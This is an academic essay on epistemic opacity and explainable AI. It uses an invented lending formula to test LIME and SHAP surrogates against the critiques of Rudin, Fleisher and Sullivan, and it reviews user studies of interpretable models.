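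Facchini and Termine could accept most of this, since they distinguish three kinds of opacity. *Access opacity* is difficulty in finding out how a system works. *Link opacity* arises when people can learn too little from a scientific model about the thing it models, as with the biologist's tree. *Semantic opacity* arises when people can't attach a meaning to the information in the system or to how the system manipulates it. None of these implies another. A bank's formula may be short and have meaningful inputs, yet explain nothing about why people who have recently moved house repay less often. Their examples show that verdicts of opacity vary with the question, but not that two equally well-informed people could give different correct verdicts on the same question.

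### A relation with four places

These accounts can be combined into one formula:

**System S is opaque to agent A about question Q at time t if A, with the means available to her at t, cannot readily find and understand a true answer to Q.**

The word "readily" allows for degrees of opacity, as Beisbart recommends, and "true" excludes the clear but false letter. Whether the bank's network counts as opaque, for example, depends on how we fill in the places in the relation.

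| Agent | Question about the network | Time | Opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | What would have got me the loan? | Before the bank writes to her | Yes |
| The applicant | What would have got me the loan? | After an accurate letter | No |
| The bank's analyst | Do people with high scores repay more often? | After several years of lending | No |
| The engineer who built it | What does this hidden unit stand for? | After several years of lending | Yes |
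| An inspector | Does it disfavour certain neighbourhoods? | Before she has tested it | Yes |

Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent and a time, but not explicitly relative to a question. The word "relevant" in his definition implies one, since an element can only be relevant to some inquiry. In a footnote, he says that relevance depends on the kind of process. Beisbart objects that people may investigate the same process with different aims, and that these aims determine what is relevant. He also rejects using the agent's own aims to determine relevance, because a process would then stop being opaque to someone merely because she didn't care about it.

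Making the question explicit avoids this difficulty. The agent doesn't have to be asking the question. The network is opaque about why it refused an applicant, whether the applicant demands an explanation or goes to another bank without asking for one.

The formula also shows how the algorithm view and the explanation view are related. If everyone agreed on a standard agent and a standard question, they could call one network more opaque than another without mentioning the agent or the question. People speak of water's boiling point in the same way, leaving out the pressure it depends on because they have agreed on a standard one. Søgaard sets such a standard for opacity when he defines it by what experts can say about why a network makes its predictions. Beisbart's standard agents are average scientists who have just built a simulation and run it for the first time, and his standard question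 is why the outcome arose. Once the agent and question are fixed, the verdict varies mainly with the system, which gives something like the algorithm view.

We get the explanation view by keeping the network, the applicant and her question the same and changing only what the bank tells her. She can't answer her question until she gets the bank's letter. Vaassen's definition works this way, and the question it keeps fixed is what causes the system's outcomes.

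Both views are therefore useful shorthand. The algorithm view is wrong only if its defenders claim that a network is opaque no matter who asks or what they want to know, because the analyst in the table has a good answer to her question. Defenders of the explanation view are mistaken if they assume that a letter answering the applicant's question also answers the inspector's.

### Can a provider choose a convenient audience?

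If every system is transparent to somebody about something, a bank might advertise its network as "transparent" because its own analysts can measure its accuracy. The claim would be true for those analysts on the question of accuracy, but it would be useless to applicants.

The bank could choose a convenient question in the same way. It might explain how the network treats people on average when applicants want to know about their own cases. It could even exploit timing by publishing a thorough account of a model it replaced last month.

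But in these cases the bank is at fault for leaving out the agent, the question or the time, and the relational view makes that omission easier to see. A shop with three steps at its door is accessible to most customers but not to one in a wheelchair. Accessibility is relative to the customer, but that doesn't entitle the shopkeeper to decide whose access counts. Someone who treats transparency as a simple property of the network has no reason to ask "transparent to whom?", so she has more trouble objecting to the advertisement.

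Deciding who ought to understand what requires an argument beyond the formula, about what people need or have a right to know. Müller bases this argument on data protection, which gives people rights to consent to the use of their data and to have certain decisions explained. Zednik bases it on the roles people have to perform. Either approach would give the refused applicant a claim of her own, regardless of what the bank's analysts understand.

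A standard agent chosen for one purpose may also be a poor choice for another. Beisbart points out that if competent scientists have difficulty understanding a simulation, laypeople will too. But laypeople may have difficulty with a simulation that scientists understand. If banks adopted his standard for lending, they could call a model transparent because average scientists understood its results, even if most applicants did not.

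### What no human could know

Essential opacity challenges the relational view in a different way. If human nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements of a simulation, the simulation is opaque to every human being, and the definition's mention of an agent hardly seems to matter. Humphreys himself often leaves the agent out and calls essential opacity a feature of computational science.

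Humphreys is aware that his argument relies on human limits. Manfred Stöckler had argued that, in principle, people could work out anything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys calls such suggestions "a philosophical fantasy". In a later passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he adds that humans can't be given unlimited memory or speed, even in principle. But opacity then depends on what humans are like, so it is still a relation, even if the same relation holds for all of us.

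A process may be opaque to some people but not to others, since people differ in the tools they use. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, using a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held that nobody could survey such a proof by hand, while Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed it with a computer's help. Beisbart, who recounts the exchange, leaves open whether a person and a computer together might count as the agent. If they do, even a process that counts as essentially opaque today may not stay so as software improves.

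Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from the agent's limitations, whether these are a lack of skill, poor practice or human nature. This might happen in systems that Wood and Rebera describe, which can rewrite their own programs while running, so that nobody can later be certain which code produced a given result. If the system kept no record, even someone with unlimited memory and speed couldn't be certain.

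This is as close as opacity comes to being independent of the agent, but it still depends on the question and the time. An observer who copied the program as it changed could have known which code was running. Even without a copy, an inspector could count how often the system's results were right. Wood and Rebera call this "in principle" opacity, but the category is narrower than that label suggests, because they also apply it to systems whose mathematics people don't yet understand, which may become clear once somebody proves the right theorem.

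Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, says that Humphreys's later work described the "representational opacity" of neural networks. A network builds its own internal representations, which are spread across many units in a form that people often can't interpret. In psychiatry, for example, specialists may choose to measure cortical thickness in brain scans and give a program those measurements. If a network instead learns its own features from the raw images, nobody may be able to tell what those features correspond to, or whether a psychiatrist would think them relevant.

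Humphreys feared that this would push scientists out of science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists can keep meaningful control over other important parts of a machine-learning system. Under the four-place formula, both may be partly right. A network can be opaque to every scientist about what its features stand for without being opaque about everything they need to know. Some causes of this opacity are intrinsic to the network, such as how its representations are spread across its units, but they make it opaque only about particular questions.

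### Is interpretability only a means?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. According to Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, she argues that people value interpretability mainly because they want AI to be ethical and trustworthy, and that they should focus on those goals because there may be other ways to reach them.

Krishnan also finds the concept of interpretability unclear. An interpretable system is supposed to be understandable, but it isn't obvious whether people should understand its prediction, its inner workings or the reasons that justify the prediction. These differ, because explaining what caused a prediction doesn't justify it. If someone asks a colleague why she gave an answer, a description of her neurons firing would be beside the point. Krishnan thinks that tracing a signal through a neural network is often no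 better.

Work on reliability gives some support to her main point. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a simulation they can't survey, so long as the process is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program, checking that its results are robust, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) extends the argument to medicine and concludes that more transparency is not always necessary for trust. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* agrees for astronomy, but only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. That condition matters for lending, because a bank has no such check on many of its mistakes. It sees whether its borrowers repay, but it seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

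Pedeferri accepts that researchers need clearer concepts but replies that explanations help people assess whether an algorithm is ethical, robust and reliable, and also protect their right to know how it assessed them. Beisbart illustrates the first benefit with a scientist who may be able to find a bug in a simulation by understanding why it produced a certain outcome. Krishnan could agree with both, since interpretability still serves other ends in these cases. She says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

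Her complaint about clarity counts against anyone who demands interpretability in general, but it has less force against someone who says what she wants to know. People can ask separately about the prediction, the inner workings or the justifying reasons, depending on what they need. Those who want explanations do, however, disagree about causes and justifications. Müller holds that an applicant who asks why a bank refused her wants a justification in terms of reasons and not just a causal explanation, whereas Vaassen's definition concerns causes. The applicant may well want both. She needs to know what made the difference so that she can plan her next application, and whether it was a good reason so that she can decide whether to complain.

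Krishnan's claim that other means might do as well is more convincing for some of these people than for others. An inspector worried about discrimination could compare the network's decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, and might never need to know how it works. The bank's shareholders may be satisfied with its record of repayments. But the applicant could have any amount of evidence that the network is accurate and fair and still not know whether to pay off her debts or increase her savings before she tries again.

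## Does a readable explanation make an opaque algorithm less opaque?

A bank that wants to keep its network can still try to tell an applicant whether paying off her debts would help. Banks usually do this with a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs. The applicant may understand the surrogate, but the bank used the network to refuse her. What she learns about the network therefore depends on whether the two models agree on what she relies on, such as the effect of paying off her debts.

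### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known program of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. To explain one refusal, it goes through four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application, for instance with a different income or debt. (To explain a verdict on a film review, it deletes words.)
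2. It runs each copy through the network and records the score.
3. It assigns each copy an importance, which is greater the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few details to the scores, so that errors on the most important copies matter most. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

**L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)**

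where f is the network and π(z) is the importance of an altered copy z. The first term, L, is the fidelity loss. It adds up π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, so it is small when the surrogate's scores are close to the network's for applications like hers. The second term, Ω, is a penalty for complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, the penalty is zero if the surrogate uses no more than a chosen number of details and infinite if it uses more, so it acts as a strict limit on length.

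Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model on applications similar to the one in question, and global fidelity is how closely it matches the model on all applications. Fidelity is often measured as the share of decisions on which the two agree. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed only for local fidelity and conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

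"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME's fidelity on classifiers of book and DVD reviews. The classifiers used at most ten words to judge any one review, so the words that mattered were known. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is encouraging, but the result comes from models that were already simple.

LIME can also show developers a serious fault in a model that nobody could read, without making the model any simpler. One program sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy was only 57.3%.

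### One formula and five applicants

An invented example shows how a surrogate can be exactly right about one applicant and wrong about another. Suppose a lender computes a score from income *i* and debt *d*, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

**score = max(0, i − 2d) + max(0, 2d − i − 1)**

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. The model is artificial, since no sensible lender would reward very heavy debt and the formula is short enough to read. But it has the form of a neural network with two hidden units, and it can represent a network with too many quirks for anyone to find.

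An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1.2 scores 0.6, so the lender refuses her. The second half of the formula is zero for her and for everyone with a similar income and debt. A local surrogate can therefore recover "score = i − 2d" exactly, and the lender tells her to reduce her debt. This is good advice, since she would get the loan with a debt of 1.0.

Now suppose the lender applies the same explanation to other people with an income of 3.

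| Debt | True score | True decision | i − 2d | Surrogate's decision | Effect of slightly less debt on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Approve | 2.0 | Approve | Rises |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Approve | 1.0 | Approve | Rises |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | Refuse | 0.6 | Refuse | Rises |
| 2.2 | 0.4 | Refuse | −1.4 | Refuse | Falls |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | Approve | −2.0 | Refuse | Falls |

The surrogate matches four decisions out of five, a fidelity of 80%. Its mistake at 2.5 is easy to catch because the lender can run both models and see that they disagree. The case at 2.2 is more dangerous. Both models refuse the man with that debt, so his case counts as a success for the surrogate. But if he pays his debt down to 2.1, his true score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and at 1.5 it falls to zero.

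The figure of 80% also depends on which people the lender tests. If their debts were 1.2, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the surrogate would match every decision, giving a fidelity of 100%. Yet it would correctly predict the effect of a small cut in debt for only one of the five.

A fresh run of LIME for the man with a debt of 2.2 could find the other half of the formula, 2d − i − 1, and correctly report that more debt would raise his score. The problem comes from applying an explanation outside the region where it holds, as when a lender puts the same formula in every letter or an applicant makes a bigger change than the explanation covers.

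Widening the region doesn't solve the problem. LIME usually measures importance as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original application and someone has to choose σ. If σ is 0.5, a copy of the first application with a debt of 1.0 has an importance of 0.85, and one with a debt of 2.2 has an importance of 0.02. If LIME instead treated all five debts in the table as equally important, the best straight line through their scores would be about 1.68 − 0.46d. That line gives the first applicant 1.13, so the surrogate would approve the person whose refusal it should explain.

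### What the three views imply

On the algorithm view, the first applicant has learned something useful about the model from the explanation, but the model is as opaque as before because the function it computes hasn't changed.

On the explanation view, her refusal is no longer opaque, because she has a true account of it that she can understand and use. If the lender sends the same account to the man with a debt of 2.2, his refusal stays opaque, even if he finds the letter clear. Whether an account is true for both applicants depends on its wording. "You would qualify with a debt of 1.0 or less" is true for both, but "The less you owe, the higher your score" is true near her application and false near his.

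On the relational view, the lender has made the model less opaque to her about one question, but she still doesn't know what would happen if she borrowed much more. An inspector who asked whether the lender favours people deep in debt would get the wrong answer from the surrogate, and would be better off without it for that question.

### Rudin's case for replacing the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should stop relying on explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. Her central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to a black box would equal the black box, so we could discard the original and use the explanation instead. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and if we can't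 tell when, we can't trust the explanation or the model.

The first part of this argument shows only that a simple explanation can't reproduce a complex model everywhere. An explanation that covers fewer cases can be entirely true. For people with an income of 3 and a debt of no more than 1.5, "score = i − 2d" is exactly what the lender computes. The second part needs amending too, because a lender can often catch the surrogate's wrong decisions by running both models and comparing the results. But this comparison can't detect a case like the one at 2.2, where the surrogate gives the right decision for the wrong reason.

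Rudin illustrates this second problem with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use no information about race beyond what is implicit in age and criminal history. Because a surrogate can imitate a model's outputs using different inputs, she prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

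Her other complaint is that explanations leave out too much. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer, but they don't show how the network used those parts. In one of her examples, a picture of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

She proposes to use models that people can read in the first place. Against COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, she sets a rule list that a learning program found. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

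- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates. The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She thinks these alternatives usually do about as well when the data are structured and have meaningful features, and says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a black box.

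She uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The first half is the algorithm view, which is why she looks for a remedy in the model. The second half is about secrecy, and she notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. But her demand for fidelity doesn't depend on the algorithm view. Anyone who holds the explanation view and wants explanations to be true should be just as worried about the man with a debt of 2.2.

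### Fleisher's reply

The philosopher Will Fleisher answers this kind of criticism in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He calls it the "rationalization objection" and reconstructs it in three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the black box, it is imperfectly faithful, and an explanation with both faults probably gives people no significant understanding. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

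His reason is that successful scientific models have both faults. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, and more accurate equations account for this, but a student who learns the law still understands gases better than before. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. Both assumptions are false, but they make it easier to see how bats benefit from sharing over repeated encounters.

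Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple enough to follow. A weight of zero shows that a detail made no important difference. LIME considers only small changes, so it picks out the causal patterns that an applicant is most likely to be able to use. Fleisher grants that a misrepresentation can have some of these features and still be a plain mistake, so he wants people to judge surrogates as they judge scientific models, by how well the evidence supports them. He admits that current methods may often fail this test, but claims that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from providing understanding.

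This reply relies on a different account of opacity from Rudin's. Fleisher calls a model transparent or interpretable *to someone* if that person can understand it well enough. He calls it explainable if it comes with an explanation that enables the person to understand why the model made its decision. On this account, an explanation can reduce opacity without changing the model.

Fleisher and Rudin are closer in practice than their theories suggest. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to prefer a readable model when it is about as accurate as an opaque one. Their disagreement matters mainly when the readable model is less accurate, and Rudin says she hasn't met such a case in high-stakes work.

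### Good and bad distortions

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone doesn't discredit an explanation, and asks which falsehoods are harmless. On the theory she applies, an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference. The ideal gas law meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature, because corrections for the interactions between molecules become negligible. Her example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the limit.

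Her test distinguishes the two refused applicants. The surrogate omits half of the formula, which makes no difference for the woman with a debt of 1.2, because that half is zero in her case, but it is the only nonzero half for the man with a debt of 2.2.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail, whether they rank details by importance, as LIME does, or describe a change that would reverse the decision. She cites earlier tests in which the best importance method approached only 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. The analogy with physics is also incomplete in a way that favours the critics, because physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure, while an applicant seldom learns where her explanation does. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating LIME's local fidelity and showing it to the user, which would partly address this problem.

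### What a local explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) analyze mathematically how much an applicant could infer from a perfectly computed explanation. Before receiving the explanation, she knows the model's output for her own application and perhaps something about what kind of model it is. Many possible functions fit what she knows. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs for other applications that was consistent with what she knew.

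Suppose the lender tells her that, at her present debt, her score falls by two points for each extra unit of debt. Günther and colleagues prove that this is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the function could bend as soon as her debt changes. It becomes informative if she knows a limit on how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change. They prove similar results for other methods. SHAP, a popular alternative to LIME, is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth and informative about trees with a known maximum depth. Collecting more explanations does not help, as long as their number is finite.

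A statement such as "you would have got the loan with a debt of 1.0" is an exception if the lender guarantees that no smaller change would have been enough. Anyone whose application differs from the applicant's by less than that change would then also be refused, however complex the model is. But the programs that lenders could use generally search for a nearby change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is NP-complete for multilayer networks.

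Without the guarantee, the statement counts as uninformative because it concerns a single point, which a random sample of applications will almost never include. This seems too harsh, since that point may be the only one the applicant cares about, and if she can reach it exactly, she gets her loan. The harder problem is that she will probably miss it slightly. By the time she reapplies, she may be a year older and earn a little more, and these differences could change a complex model's decision.

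The standard is also strict because it requires certainty. A network trained on ordinary lending data may seldom bend as sharply as the proofs allow. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities for later work. They accept that uninformative explanations can still help find faults in a program, as LIME did with the newsgroup messages.

They attribute the failures of local explanations to the complexity of the models, not to badly designed explanation methods, which supports the algorithm view. But by their own definition, whether an explanation is informative depends on what its recipient already knows. An engineer who knows that the lender's model is simple can learn something from a sentence that is uninformative to the applicant. The lender could remove much of this difference by adding that, at the applicant's income, the formula is exact for debts of up to 1.5.

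### When explanation methods disagree

Someone who doubts one explanation might ask for a second, such as one from SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among her details. It reveals the details one at a time and averages each one's effect on the score over every possible order. Analysts usually take the reference score from a sample of other applicants.

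The choice of reference can completely change SHAP's explanation. The applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 1.2, scores 1.4 lower than a reference applicant with the same income and a debt of 0.5, and SHAP attributes the whole difference to her debt. She scores 2.0 lower than a reference applicant with the same debt and an income of 5, and SHAP attributes that whole difference to her income. Both explanations are correct, and neither matches LIME's, which gives a weight to each detail.

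In practice, different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 said they had often seen this happen. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

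The same team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On a neural network trained on seven details about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that details near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On photographs divided into patches, however, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know how to choose.

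Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. They suggest that complexity makes disagreement worse. But the methods also disagreed about the logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a model is opaque.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements are unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same details, then that they use the same reference, and finally that neither has a large approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is substantive. This is sound advice for an analyst, but it does little to help an applicant, who receives one list of reasons and doesn't know that another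 reference would have produced a different one.

An explanation can depend heavily on the method used to produce it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used LIME and SHAP to rank the details that mattered most to a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten, but the order differed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME's most important detail, whether the applicant owned a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. The paper warns against averaging the two lists because the result would be "not the consensus of anything".

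Explanations can also vary when the method stays the same. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same application can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise, but *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats the noise as large enough to need measuring before any other comparison. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored LIME and SHAP for robustness on a neural network, using bank and home-equity loan data. Both averaged below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability, and the paper excluded them from the rest of its analysis.

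However, stability and fidelity are different virtues. In the invented example, a faithful explanation has to change between a debt of 1.4 and one of 2.1, because the effect of debt reverses. If the lender told everyone "score = i − 2d", its explanation would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

Changing the model can affect an explanation as much as changing the explanation method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that made the same predictions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

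This could just as well be a success of the explanations as a defect, though the paper's name for it, "explanation lottery", suggests a defect. Two models can make the same yes-or-no decisions and still respond differently to a change in someone's details, as the lender's formula and its surrogate do at a debt of 2.2. Faithful explanations of two such models *should* differ. The finding does count against testing a surrogate only by its decisions, because matching decisions are weak evidence that the surrogate reaches them for the same reasons as the original model.

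### Explanations that someone has chosen

A dishonest lender can exploit the way LIME and SHAP work. Both test a model on altered applications, and because LIME changes each detail independently, many of its versions describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The lender could build a model that discriminates when an application looks realistic and decides fairly when it doesn't. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models along these lines in 2020, and LIME and SHAP consistently made them look fair, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts.

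A bank could also keep its unfair model and explain it with a surrogate that looks fair, which researchers call "fairwashing". The bank searches among simple models for one that reproduces most of the unfair model's decisions without appearing to use, say, race. Because the bank selects the surrogate for high fidelity, that fidelity doesn't show that the original model is fair. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

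Someone who gives only true explanations can still choose which ones to give. The lender could tell the man with a debt of 2.2 that he would qualify if he owed 1.0, or that he would qualify if he owed 2.5. Both statements are true, but the first sounds like prudent advice, while the second would reveal that something is badly wrong with the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) is about this kind of selection.

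The information a lender leaves out matters most to people who want to challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result. It finds that LIME and similar methods are of limited value for contesting. The woman with a debt of 1.2 received an accurate explanation and knows how to get her loan. Her best ground for complaint is that the lender approves people with her income and more than twice her debt, but the explanation gives her no reason to suspect this.

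## What do experiments with people show about readable models and readable explanations?

Experiments can test whether people draw the right conclusions from an explanation, and can also partly test the rival accounts of opacity. If opacity is a property of the trained model, people should understand a simple model better than a complex one, regardless of how the models are presented. If it is a property of the explanation, their understanding should change when they see different information about the same model.

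### A price formula, visible and hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, whom they recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only two features:

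**price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000**

The other version used these two facts and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment and the model's predictions, but only some saw the formula. On the ordinary apartments, the two versions' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

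The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The guesses measure what Lipton calls simulatability.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best (p < 0.001). People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who had the same model with its formula hidden. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same pattern.

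This result partly supports both views. The shorter formula was easier to predict, as the algorithm view implies, but most of its advantage depended on people seeing it. The published test statistics imply that hiding the formulas cut the advantage to about a quarter of its size in the first experiment and about a seventh in the second, where the remaining advantage could be due to chance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They found no significant difference, although in the first experiment people said they were slightly more confident in the visible model. Following the model would have helped, because on ordinary apartments its estimates were more accurate than the participants' own.

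The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the two-feature formula prices at about $1.5 million. Surprisingly, people who could see a formula corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the cause of the error was on their screens.

One possible reason is information overload. People may have been so busy with the numbers in the formula that they overlooked the strange apartment. Another is anchoring. People who could see the short formula had just correctly guessed the model's high prediction, and that guess may have raised their own estimate. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes.

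The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less (p < 0.001), so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. Among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, since the message would help anyone who had missed the problem, whatever the reason. Some of the harm may also have remained, because for the more unusual of the two apartments in this experiment, the remaining gap was in the same direction (p = 0.10).

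Earlier work also suggests that explanations can be too long. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment in which 100 people spent more time on larger explanations and were less satisfied with them.

### Readable models against random forests

In these experiments, the researchers made a "black box" by hiding a readable formula. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) instead used models that are hard to read even with full access. The 168 participants who worked in education used models that predicted whether Portuguese students would fail their final year of school. The 168 who worked in real estate used models that predicted whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

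Each participant worked with one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Only some were shown a SHAP chart with the forest. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the feature that had the most influence on its predictions overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

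Readable models had no significant advantage on either task in either field. Of the 76 people who used the decision tree for houses, no more than 30 gave the same answer about which feature was most important, so at most 39% could have been right. Many chose the feature tested at the top of the tree or one tested near the bottom. By contrast, 71 of the 84 people who used the regression agreed on one feature, as did 75 of the 88 who used the forest and its SHAP chart.

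Participants in both fields found the readable models more confusing than the forests, and those in real estate also felt they understood the readable models less. Bell and colleagues summarise their results as showing no difference on any of the four measures, but their own tests show these differences.

The results count against the idea that people will understand a readable model better no matter how it is presented. They don't show that people can understand a forest without an explanation, because everyone also saw a list of features ranked by their importance to the model, which is itself a short explanation. That list may be why the forest without SHAP did well. If so, the result favours the explanation view.

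The tasks were also crude. A participant who knew nothing about the model could guess that a student with a poor first-year grade would fail, and each participant made only one such prediction per model. The question about the most important feature concerned the whole model but appeared beside the record of a single student or house. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this confused some people.

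They compare their participants to people who can use a television without knowing how it produces a picture. This is close to Vaassen's point about the volume switch. But a viewer learns what each button does by pressing it many times, and these participants had no such practice.

### What data scientists missed

Experts have trouble with explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers set up six common problems for the participants to find. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

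Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. One saw the jump and said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Some participants used charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can read each feature's effect directly. Others used SHAP charts of a model built from many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

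Kaur and colleagues then showed the same charts to 197 data scientists in a survey. For each kind of chart, they asked what the axis with the scores represented. At most 5.6% described it accurately, and about half didn't understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

People with the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly than people with SHAP, felt more confident, and found the work less demanding. The simpler model may have been easier to understand, or better charts could account for the whole advantage. The two groups saw different charts because computing SHAP explanations for the additive model would have taken too long.

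In about half of the surveys, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they weren't significantly more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did.

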